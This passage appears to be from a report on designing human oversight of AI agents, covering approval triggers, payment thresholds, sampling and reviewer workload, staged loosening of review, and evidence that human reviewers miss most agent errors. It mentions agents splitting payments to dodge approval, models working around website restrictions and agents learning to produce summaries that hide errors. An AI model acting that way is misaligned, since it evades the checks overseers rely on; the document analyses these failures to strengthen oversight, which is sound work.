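For some agents, the trigger for approval covers nearly every action. A customer service agent talks only to outsiders, and every payment by a purchasing agent goes to a supplier. The deployer then has to narrow the trigger, for example by exempting replies to people who wrote first. The agent would still need approval to write to anyone else, but it could insult someone in a reply without review.

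The FSB's draft narrowed it by specifically mentioning customers' funds. This makes sense because a company has a strong incentive to set suitable triggers when its own money is at risk, but may set them too loosely when somebody else would bear the loss.

### Novel actions

The triggers described so far work only if someone has foreseen the dangerous act. A novelty trigger instead sends anything the agent has not done before to a person for approval, such as a payment to a new supplier or the first use of a tool. IMDA's checkpoint for unusual behaviour and the draft FSB checkpoint for steps outside the agent's original scope are both triggers of this kind.

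Every payment is new in some respect, even if only in its invoice number, so the deployer has to choose what to compare. IMDA's delivery route example, for example, compares an action with a median. The retailer could require approval for any invoice more than three times the supplier's median, and for any payment to a bank account it has not paid before. Under the second rule, an existing supplier with new bank details would count as new.

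Reviewers will be busy in the first weeks, which is reasonable because nearly everything is new and nobody yet knows how the agent behaves. This period can recur. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's observation that agents' actions and capabilities can change, especially with new tools or prompts. A deployer that gives the agent a new tool or replaces its model should treat the old record as out of date.

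Sending unusual actions to a person for approval doesn't catch mistakes that look routine. Claude's first sale of metal cubes below cost was unusual, but by the twentieth, such sales were normal business. Fraudsters can exploit the same weakness with a fake invoice that copies a regular supplier's layout and usual amount.

### Deriving a payment threshold

An amount of money is the easiest trigger to write down. A short calculation gives a better starting point than the round number companies often choose.

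Let p be the probability that a payment is harmful, V the amount, d the reviewer's catch rate and c the cost of one review. Assume that a harmful payment loses the whole amount. Without review, the expected loss on a payment is p × V. A reviewer prevents the share d of that loss, so a review saves p × d × V on average. It is worth its cost when

p × d × V > c

which means that the payment has to exceed the threshold

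V* = c / (p × d)

Suppose that a review costs the retailer $5 (about five minutes of work at $60 an hour), that one payment in 1,000 is harmful, and that reviewers catch 80% of harmful payments. The threshold is then 5 / (0.001 × 0.8), or $6,250, because reviewers have to check 1,250 payments at $5 each to stop one harmful payment. Checking smaller payments costs more than it saves.

If reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful payments, it takes about 7,350 checks to stop one, and the threshold rises to about $36,800. The 13.6% is a measured rate, and its source is discussed in the section on how well human reviewers catch an agent's errors.

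So according to the formula, a company with poor reviewers should review fewer payments, because each review prevents less loss. But the company can also try to improve the reviewing. If spending ten minutes per payment instead of five raised the catch rate from 13.6% to 80%, each review would cost $10 and the threshold would fall from $36,800 to $12,500.

Some payments are riskier than others, but the formula treats them all the same. If one in 100 payments to recently changed bank accounts is harmful, the threshold for those payments is $625, a tenth of the general one. Triggers therefore work better in combination, with a low threshold for new accounts and a high one for suppliers the company has paid for years.

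It also counts the full payment as the loss. If the retailer usually recovers half of a mistaken payment, the threshold doubles to $12,500. But one very large loss could close the business, which an average doesn't reflect, so a small company might sensibly review every payment above a tenth of its cash, whatever the formula gives. V also excludes harm to outsiders unless the company has to pay for it.

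The most serious omission is the legitimate payments that reviewers wrongly refuse. Suppose reviewers refuse 2% of good payments, and each wrong refusal costs a flat $50 in phone calls and late fees. This adds about $1 to the cost of a review and raises the threshold modestly, from $6,250 to $7,500.

Review can lose money at every amount if the cost of a wrong refusal grows with the payment, as it may when a supplier holds back a large delivery. If a wrong refusal costs 5% of the amount, wrong refusals cost about $1 for every $1,000 of payments under review, while even the reviewers who catch 80% prevent only 80 cents of loss. No threshold can fix that. The retailer would have to make refusals cheaper, for example by having the reviewer phone the supplier before refusing, or send reviewers only payments that are more likely to be harmful.

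Finally, the formula assumes that c and d don't change with the number of requests. But a lower threshold sends reviewers more requests, and they catch less as they tire.

### Split payments and running totals

With an approval threshold of $6,250, splitting a $30,000 payment into five payments of $6,000 avoids the need for approval. Similarly, banks in the United States must report cash transactions above $10,000, and customers who split their deposits to avoid these reports commit a crime called structuring.

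An agent's payments can be split without a criminal being involved. A supplier may send one invoice per delivery. The agent may also split a payment itself, because large payments stall while small ones go through, and an agent pursuing a goal tends to find a method that works, much as Anthropic's models worked around restrictions on real websites.

The usual answer is to count payments together. EU payment law, which binds banks and other payment providers, is a good model. Providers must normally apply strong customer authentication to an online payment, in which the customer confirms the payment with two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. Under technical standards from 2018, a provider may skip this for a remote payment of up to €30, but only if the payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The provider chooses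 which limit to use.

Somebody who splits €300 into ten payments of €30 would stay within the single-payment limit every time, but the limit on the running total would require the provider to ask for authentication before the halfway point. The count then starts again from zero, so the rule makes the customer authenticate at intervals but doesn't cap what they can spend.

Authentication establishes who is paying but not whether the payment is wise. The counter is the part to copy for oversight of agents.

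India takes another approach to recurring payments, such as subscriptions. In June 2022 the Reserve Bank of India, whose rules bind banks and card issuers, raised the limit for automatic charges without extra authentication to 15,000 rupees. In December 2023 it set a higher limit of 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual fund investments and credit card bills. These limits apply to each charge, with no cumulative limit. The mandate, which the customer authenticates at the start, protects against many small charges. If the charges can vary, the customer also sets a maximum. The bank must notify the customer at least 24 hours before each charge so that the customer can opt out.

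The Indian model suits an agent that pays the same suppliers every month. But a customer who doesn't read the notice has in effect consented, which is a problem with any approval rule that treats silence as consent.

The retailer could borrow from both. A running total per supplier, say $6,250 over any seven days, would send the second of those $6,000 payments to a reviewer. The period should roll, since a total that resets every Monday would let an agent make one payment on Sunday night and another the next morning without review. If several agents pay the same supplier, they need a shared counter, so the software applying the trigger must run outside any one of them. The reviewer should also see the earlier payments, because the payment that exceeds the limit looks harmless on its own.

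A fraudster can respond by inventing more suppliers. Requiring approval for the first payment to any new account is a better defence than capping total daily payments, because a person then has to approve each invented supplier before it is paid. A daily cap has to leave room for ordinary variation. If the agent normally pays out $200,000 a day and the cap is 20% higher, the fraudster can take $40,000 on an average day without exceeding it.

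### Harmless steps that add up

Running totals work for payments because they are all in the same unit. Different kinds of actions can also combine into a harmful act, but there is no obvious way to add them up.

In a common form of invoice fraud, a thief poses as a regular supplier and emails the retailer asking it to update the supplier's bank details. The agent edits the supplier's record, and two days later it pays the supplier's usual $4,000 invoice into the thief's account. Neither step looks alarming, because the edit costs nothing and is easy to reverse, and the payment is below the threshold and made out to a familiar name.

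Leaks can happen in the same way. An agent reads customer records to prepare a report, saves the report in a folder and later sends a supplier a link to that folder. A reviewer who sees only the last step can't tell that the link leads to a report based on customer records.

A deployer can write triggers that take history into account. "Any payment to an account whose details changed in the past 30 days" would stop the invoice fraud, and "any message to an outsider after the agent has read customer records" would stop the leak. Both need software that records what the agent has done, and someone has to think of each combination in advance. With 20 types of action there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so nobody will write a rule for each.

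The Financial Stability Board suggested a broader remedy in its draft. Firms would record an agent's key intermediate steps and pay particular attention to which tools and data it uses, since an unusual pattern may show that the agent has gone beyond its task. Firms wouldn't have to predict a particular combination, but they would tend to discover a problem after the fact, when the $4,000 may already be gone.

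It is more practical to concentrate prior approval on steps that send money or information outside the company's control. An agent can then read, draft and calculate without asking. The invoice fraud required a payment and the leak required a message, so both involved such a step. The approval request has to include the steps that led to it. A reviewer who sees only "$4,000 to a regular supplier" will approve the payment, but would have a reason to call and check if the request also showed "bank details changed on Tuesday after an email."

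## Setting how often people must review

Once a deployer has chosen which actions people should look at, it has to decide how many to check and when. This depends mostly on how many hours reviewers have.

Suppose a quick check of a payment takes two minutes and a reviewer costs $60 an hour. Checking all 2,000 of the retailer's daily payments would take about 67 hours, slightly more than eight full-time reviewers could manage in a day without breaks, and would cost $4,000. Checking a random 5% sample, or 100 payments, would take one person 3 hours and 20 minutes and cost $200.

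### What a random sample catches

Sampling catches a harmful payment only if the sample includes it and the reviewer notices the problem. If s is the sampling rate and d the reviewer's catch rate, the probability of both is s × d. With k harmful payments, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s·d)^k

because (1 − s·d)^k is the chance that every one of them gets through. With a catch rate of 80%, the retailer's options look like this:

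| Share of payments checked | Reviewing time per day | Chance of catching a single harmful payment | Chance of catching at least one of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 minutes | 0.8% | 15% |
| 5% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 4% | 56% |
| 20% | 13 hours 20 minutes | 16% | 97% |
| 100% | 67 hours | 80% | almost 100% |

Sampling usually finds faults that repeat but is unlikely to stop a disaster that happens once. If someone had checked 5% of Claude's vending machine sales, the chance of spotting at least one metal cube sold below cost would have passed 95% by the 74th such sale. After finding one, staff could have searched the log for the others. Checking 5% of the changes Amazon's Kiro made would probably have missed the one that took down the service.

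The formula treats each catch as independent of the others, so it overstates how well sampling works when the faults are identical. A reviewer who doesn't recognise a forged invoice today probably won't recognise the same forgery tomorrow. Suppose an 80% catch rate means that reviewers always spot four out of five kinds of fault and never spot the fifth. The chance of catching at least one of twenty identical faulty payments then falls from 56% to 51%, and even checking every payment leaves a 20% chance of missing all twenty.

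A deployer can make better use of the same review hours by checking riskier payments more often. If 40 of the day's payments go to new or recently changed bank accounts, checking all of them takes 80 minutes. The remaining two hours cover about 3% of the other payments. The chance of catching a single harmful payment rises from 4% to 80% if it goes to one of these accounts, and drops from 4% to about 2.4% otherwise. The change is worthwhile if fraud is concentrated in these accounts, as it usually is in schemes that redirect a supplier's payments.

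The selection also has to be unpredictable. Checking every twentieth payment covers 5%, but anyone who learns the pattern can avoid review, so software outside the agent should draw the sample at random.

### Batches and fixed intervals

In a batch review, a person looks at many actions together, such as the payments the bank will send that evening. The time saving comes from approving payments as a group, since reading each one separately takes as long as before. If software can show that 1,900 of 2,000 payments match a purchase order, a known account and a usual amount, the reviewer can approve those together and read the other 100 one by one.

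That takes about as long as the 5% sample, but it directs the reviewer to the odd payments. Reviewing a batch also makes it easier to see some problems that are hidden when requests are reviewed one at a time, such as two invoices for the same delivery. But a fake invoice that copies a regular supplier's will end up among the 1,900 that nobody reads. It helps to read a small random sample of those as well as all the odd payments.

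Checks at fixed intervals limit how long a fault can continue before someone has a chance to find it. If an agent overpays each of 50 suppliers by $20 a day, it loses $1,000 a day. A weekly check lets the loss reach about $7,000 and a monthly one about $30,000, assuming the reviewer notices the fault at the first check.

A rule has to specify both the review interval and the sampling rate, because "monthly review" could mean reading every payment from the past month or glancing at ten of them. The right interval depends on how long the damage can still be repaired. If a supplier will refund an overpayment within 60 days, a monthly check leaves time to ask for the money back, but a quarterly check often happens after the deadline.

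### A ceiling on each reviewer's workload

A retailer's review schedule that works in March can fail in December, when the agent makes more payments but the retailer has the same staff. Reviewers also become less attentive as requests increase, so they may keep up with the queue while checking very little.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a limit on reviewers' workload. The report was written for Australia's industry department as analysis and guidance, and does not commit the government to anything. A deployer would define the largest workload a reviewer can sustain in a given period, for each level of risk. It would then track signs of overload, including the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each request and how often reviewers override the agent. If the load exceeded the limit, the system would have to slow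 down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

At the retailer, someone who reviews for six hours a day at two minutes per payment can check 180. If 5% of payments are reviewed, one reviewer is enough for up to 3,600 payments a day. If the agent tries to make 5,000 a day before Christmas, the sample grows to 250, and the reviewer would have only about 86 seconds for each unless there is a ceiling on payments. The software enforces that ceiling by holding the agent to 3,600 payments a day until the retailer assigns a second reviewer.

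The proposal limits the agent's speed to what reviewers can keep up with, whereas normally the agent's speed determines how carefully people review. This is its main merit, but companies may resist it because the limit takes effect when business is busiest. A manager could get around the limit by cutting the sampling rate to 3%, so the deployer needs to fix both the sampling rate and the ceiling, and let nobody change either during a rush.

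Reid and colleagues leave the deployer to set the ceiling. The deployer can find it by planting known errors in the queue and raising the workload until reviewers start to miss more of them. The separate figures for each level of risk also matter, because someone who can check 180 routine payments might manage only 20 changes to access permissions, each of which requires finding out who asked for the change and why.

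### Review that loosens as the agent proves reliable

Under a fixed schedule, people review an agent as often after a year of good work as on its first day. The alternative is to review it often at first and less often as evidence of good work accumulates.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, supports this approach in a companion report on agents. Under Principle 10, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. They recommend relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They say developers should base this change on performance data instead of fixing the level of autonomy in advance.

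The retailer could review every payment for $4,000 a day, so "cannot" is too strong in its case. But if the agent takes ten separate actions for each payment, reviewing every action would take more than 80 people.

Users already loosen review informally. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's usage data, which suggest that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. Under a written schedule, somebody has to decide to loosen review and justify that decision. Principle 10 is not binding, though, and it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

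Utah has put numbers on the idea. The state can suspend a professional rule for one company for a limited time, on conditions set out in a signed agreement. Those conditions bind the company, and the state can end the arrangement at any time. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the review loosens in three stages:

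- For the first 100 patients, physicians review each prescription before it goes out.
- For the next 400, the AI sends the prescriptions and a physician reviews them weekly afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that companies in pilots of this kind must meet performance benchmarks, as well as a patient count, to advance. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To apply for the second, the company needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, and the AI must not have missed a single "hard stop", a rule that excludes patients such as minors and pregnant women.

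Other Utah pilots have longer schedules, even though their AI may only renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. For Legion Health's renewals of psychiatric medication, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to review the first 250 requests before renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards. Their agreement with the AI must exceed 98% in the first stage and 99% in the second. Monthly reviews of random samples follow. The length of these schedules seems to depend more on how much harm an error could do than on how difficult the task is. A wrong acne cream mostly causes redness or peeling, while a mistake with an antidepressant can be far more serious.

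Doctronic, whose AI renews a much wider range of drugs, began under a similar plan. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) provides for review before renewal for the first 250 patients and after renewal for the next 1,000. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford paper, predicted that the pilot would "swiftly" become one of the first large deployments of an autonomous agent in medicine. But after about three months, physicians were still authorising every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page.

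The state has since tightened the first stage. Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions within each group of medications before that group can advance, instead of the original 250 in total. This is a sensible correction because, with nearly 200 drugs on the list, a total of 250 could include just one or two prescriptions for some of them.

### What counts as agreement

A schedule based on agreement rates also depends on how the deployer counts agreement. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state has released five months of Doctronic results. According to a summary in Human Progress, the AI recommended a refill in 72% of cases, and at least one of two physicians agreed with it in 97% of those.

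"At least one of two" is a generous standard. If each physician independently rejected 17% of the AI's recommendations, both would reject the same one only about 3% of the time, and the reported agreement would still be 97%. Physicians' judgements are not independent, so the true rejection rate is probably lower than 17%. But the reported agreement would be much lower if both physicians had to agree.

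Some disagreements are also harmless. In the early Doctronic cases where the AI and the clinicians disagreed, the company assessed the risk to patients as between none and "minor-to-moderate". The AI passed 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Such referrals take up time without endangering patients, so anyone setting a review schedule should count them separately from refills that a physician would have refused.

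### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes 100 reviewed cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^100. If p were 3%, this would happen about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the record rules out only failure rates above roughly 3%. In general, if an agent has no failures in n cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

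For 500 clean cases the upper bound is 0.6%, which at the retailer's volume allows up to 12 harmful payments a day. To show that no more than one payment in 1,000 is harmful, the retailer needs about 3,000 clean checks, or 100 hours of reviewing. For one in 10,000, it needs 30,000 clean checks, or 1,000 hours. The true rate may be much lower than the upper bound, but anyone who wants to loosen review still has to be able to accept a rate that high.

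These figures assume that reviewers catch every failure. If they don't, some of the "clean" cases are failures nobody noticed, so careless review makes an agent look ready for less review. Allowing for missed failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × d), where d is the catch rate. With 500 cases and a catch rate of 80%, the bound rises to 0.75%. With the measured rate of 13.6% used earlier for payment thresholds, it is about 4.4%, or 88 harmful payments a day.

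Utah's acne pilot sets a 95% benchmark for agreement. Five disagreements in 100 prescriptions would meet it, but the true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 10%. There is also evidence from before the pilot. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports over 96% agreement in the company's internal tests. A sample that large gives a precise estimate of the agreement rate for cases like those tested. The live stage checks whether real patients, with their own photographs and imperfectly remembered medical histories, resemble those cases.

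The hard stops do require a perfect record, but the only relevant cases are the patients whom the AI should have stopped, and there are far fewer than 100 of them. If there were ten such patients and the AI stopped all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. A better test would include a few hundred simulated patients who are pregnant, under 18 or otherwise excluded.

The rule of three is also unreliable if a company can keep trying until it gets a run without failures. An agent that fails in 2% of cases has about a 13% chance of completing 100 without a failure. If each failure restarts the count, the agent will eventually qualify by luck. Whoever approves the change should see the whole record, including the abandoned runs.

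The count of failures also doesn't reflect their size. Five hundred correct payments for printer paper are weak evidence about a $200,000 payment for a warehouse system, a kind of payment the agent may never have handled. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* similarly says that one successful run can show a task is feasible but provides little evidence about rare, severe failures. A deployer can loosen review for small payments to known suppliers and keep prior approval for the rest, because the record only covers the kind of action that produced it.

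### What should restart the schedule

In Utah, a company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The AI then immediately stops acting on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

But somebody may already have been hurt by the time an incident triggers a reset, and a change to the agent is an earlier signal. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that performance is a property of the whole configuration: the model, the software around it, the environment in which it acts and the person or institution that gives it authority. It cites research on coding agents in which changing the commands and feedback available to a model affected the results. An agent's track record therefore may not carry over when it is given a new tool, even if the model is the same.

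An agent should return to the stricter review schedule when it gets a new model or tool, wider permissions, or substantially different instructions. It should also return to that schedule when it starts a new kind of work, such as paying suppliers in another country, because its record contains no such cases. *Agent-Native Applications* describes systems that can add or rearrange their own agents and tools while running. A person may not notice such a change in time, so the software has to detect it and restore the stricter schedule automatically.

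Resetting everything after every update would take a lot of staff time. If the retailer wants 3,000 clean checks and its provider releases a new model each month, requalification will take 100 hours a month. The retailer could avoid much of this work by running the new version on old invoices in a sandbox and having people review only the payments on which the two versions differ. This wouldn't test situations missing from the old invoices, so the retailer should still review more live payments than usual for the first week or two. It also needs a contract that obliges the provider to announce updates, so that it knows when to run these checks.

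If an agent's behavior drifts without an update, old checks gradually become less informative, so the retailer could count only those from the past three months. The retailer should also keep some random review permanently. Reviewers who rarely see a case lose practice, which is one reason Reid and colleagues suggest leaving a share of decisions to people.

The minimum for that permanent rate depends on how quickly the retailer needs to notice a decline in the agent's performance. Suppose the agent begins to make 20 harmful payments a day. With a 5% sample and an 80% catch rate, a reviewer will catch the first one after about two days on average. With a 1% sample, it takes about a week, by which time the agent has made well over 100 harmful payments.

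## How well human reviewers catch an agent's errors

The 13.6% catch rate used earlier to calculate a payment threshold comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. The experiment tested whether people would stop a dangerous action when an agent asked for permission to take it, and most didn't.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company replaced most of these prompts with automated review, in which another AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones.

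For the experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

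Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Automated review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show it. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly and would have missed the command at any point, which could explain part of the drop.

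Automated review also blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused. It blocked another 800 that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the software alone. Testers caught about 5% of the commands that the software missed and 15% of those it blocked. This suggests that a person who clicks through the same prompts would be a weak backstop for the software.

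Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to justify a change to it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and they might have looked harder if their own databases had been at risk. But people tend to take more care when they know they're being evaluated, and Anthropic used commands that were clearly dangerous. The finding that habitual approval catches little seems solid, but the size of the gap is less certain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the automated review missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Simon Willison, a software developer who accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safer, notes that even the newer version let 11% through.

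### What users do on real projects

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. The high approval rate for prompts doesn't prove that users are careless, since even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless.

A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in terms of the user's goal. Anthropic says users tend to most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. The 39% doesn't measure how many errors users catch, though, because a user may reject a safe plan just to have the work done differently. A user who approves a plan also hasn't checked the details of each action. Even so, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

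Many users let agents run commands without asking them first. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt didn't tell the user enough to make a decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, so even a reviewer who reads the whole prompt can't catch the error.

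Anthropic also compared manual approval with automated review in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

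This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Nobody assigned the users to a mode at random, and people with riskier work may prefer manual approval. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the share of sessions flagged may differ between modes. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 automated ones, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 automated ones, making manual approval slightly safer.

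Anthropic itself still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems in person.

### Rules that mostly say "ask"

Most people can't read programming commands, but software can describe an agent's actions to them in plain language. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well this works with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

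Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and passed the others to the participant. In the third, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Design | Participants | Average number of prompts | Share of the seven extra actions blocked | Share of extra actions approved when prompted |
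|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review that passes on doubtful actions | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Participants' own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The automated review correctly sent all seven extra actions to the participants, who still approved 46% of them.

Participants who wrote rules in advance blocked the least. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". An "ask" rule postpones the decision until a prompt appears, and participants usually approved the action then. They had approved 133 of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group. Participants reported high control under all three designs, so reviewers' sense of control is a poor measure of how well they are doing.

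The approval rate in the last row is high partly because participants who strongly objected to a kind of action could set it to "never". They then received no prompts about it and were no longer counted. This exclusion doesn't affect the share of actions blocked, because that figure covers everyone in the group.

Yan initially assigned people to the groups at random, but later recruited extra participants only for the group that wrote rules. The result was similar without them. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gap between the rule-writing group and the group that approved every action remained statistically significant, but the gap with automated review did not. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't establish why people with their own rules approved more.

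A more basic problem is that approving an extra action isn't always a mistake. Some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance, especially as the money wasn't real. But some approvals contradicted the answers participants had given about similar actions before the simulated day began. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group received a prompt about an action for which they had answered "never", and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

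Even the worst of these groups blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were ones they might want to refuse. Anthropic's testers were looking for a single bad command in a long series of technical ones. The retailer's reviewers are in a situation closer to that of Anthropic's testers, because harmful payments are rare and most of the queue is routine.

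### Checking finished work

Reviewers often judge a finished piece of work instead of a single action. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers each work on six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the study's checks. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects, or 39%.

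Most of them did try to check the code. In all but six of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the compulsory check, but their efforts fell short at different points:

- In 40 cases, they tested something related to the task's requirements.
- In 35, the test produced evidence of the defect.
- In 30, they recognised the defect.
- In 26, they fixed it. They fixed two more in other ways.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen it at once, because the balance should have been zero. An audit log that records only "reviewer ran tests" would not show which of these tests the reviewer ran.

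The participants rarely knew when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The time they spent was a better indicator of success. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code.

A better display of an agent's work may not help reviewers catch many more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 12 people used Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent from Microsoft that shows its plan and each step. When they asked it how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

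Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence gives deployers reason to doubt that a clearer display will solve the problem. Across the studies, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

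### Why reviewers miss errors

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that occurs when someone has to approve many actions. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or tiredness rather than trust in the agent.

Fatigue can also help an attacker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

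The EU's AI Act warns about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output. This bias can affect even a well-rested reviewer, so shortening the review queue won't necessarily remove it. In an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The AI systems only made recommendations about people, rather than acting as agents, but an employer who uses an agent to rank job applicants relies on the same kind of overseer.

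A third explanation is that reviewers lose skill. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that as machines take over routine work, operators get less practice and know less about what is happening, but still have to step in when something goes wrong. The cases left to them are the rare and difficult ones, which they are least prepared to handle. At the retailer, an employee who no longer pays invoices will gradually forget what a normal one from each supplier looks like.

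In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that supervising AI agents wears down the attention, judgement and knowledge that supervision requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve any fluent explanation, the agents learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that make later errors harder to notice.

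Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough, since agents' abilities are growing fast.

The reply makes sense, but much of the evidence for lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from older kinds of automation. Nobody seems to have followed a group of agent overseers for a year or two to measure whether they catch fewer errors over time. There is better evidence for a decline within a single session.

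In 2022, the public policy researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of algorithms in government. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that adding a person can make a flawed system look acceptable. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a system. The recent experiments on agents provide such evidence, and so far it mostly supports Green's conclusion.

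### Where human review did better

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants readily noticed faulty code when a visible failure pointed to it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that reviewers need to know the work itself more than the tool.

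Feedback may also help. After three tasks, participants saw how their code had actually performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. In the second round, they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

Seeing an agent fail may help reviewers catch errors only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a single success is enough to make people relax.

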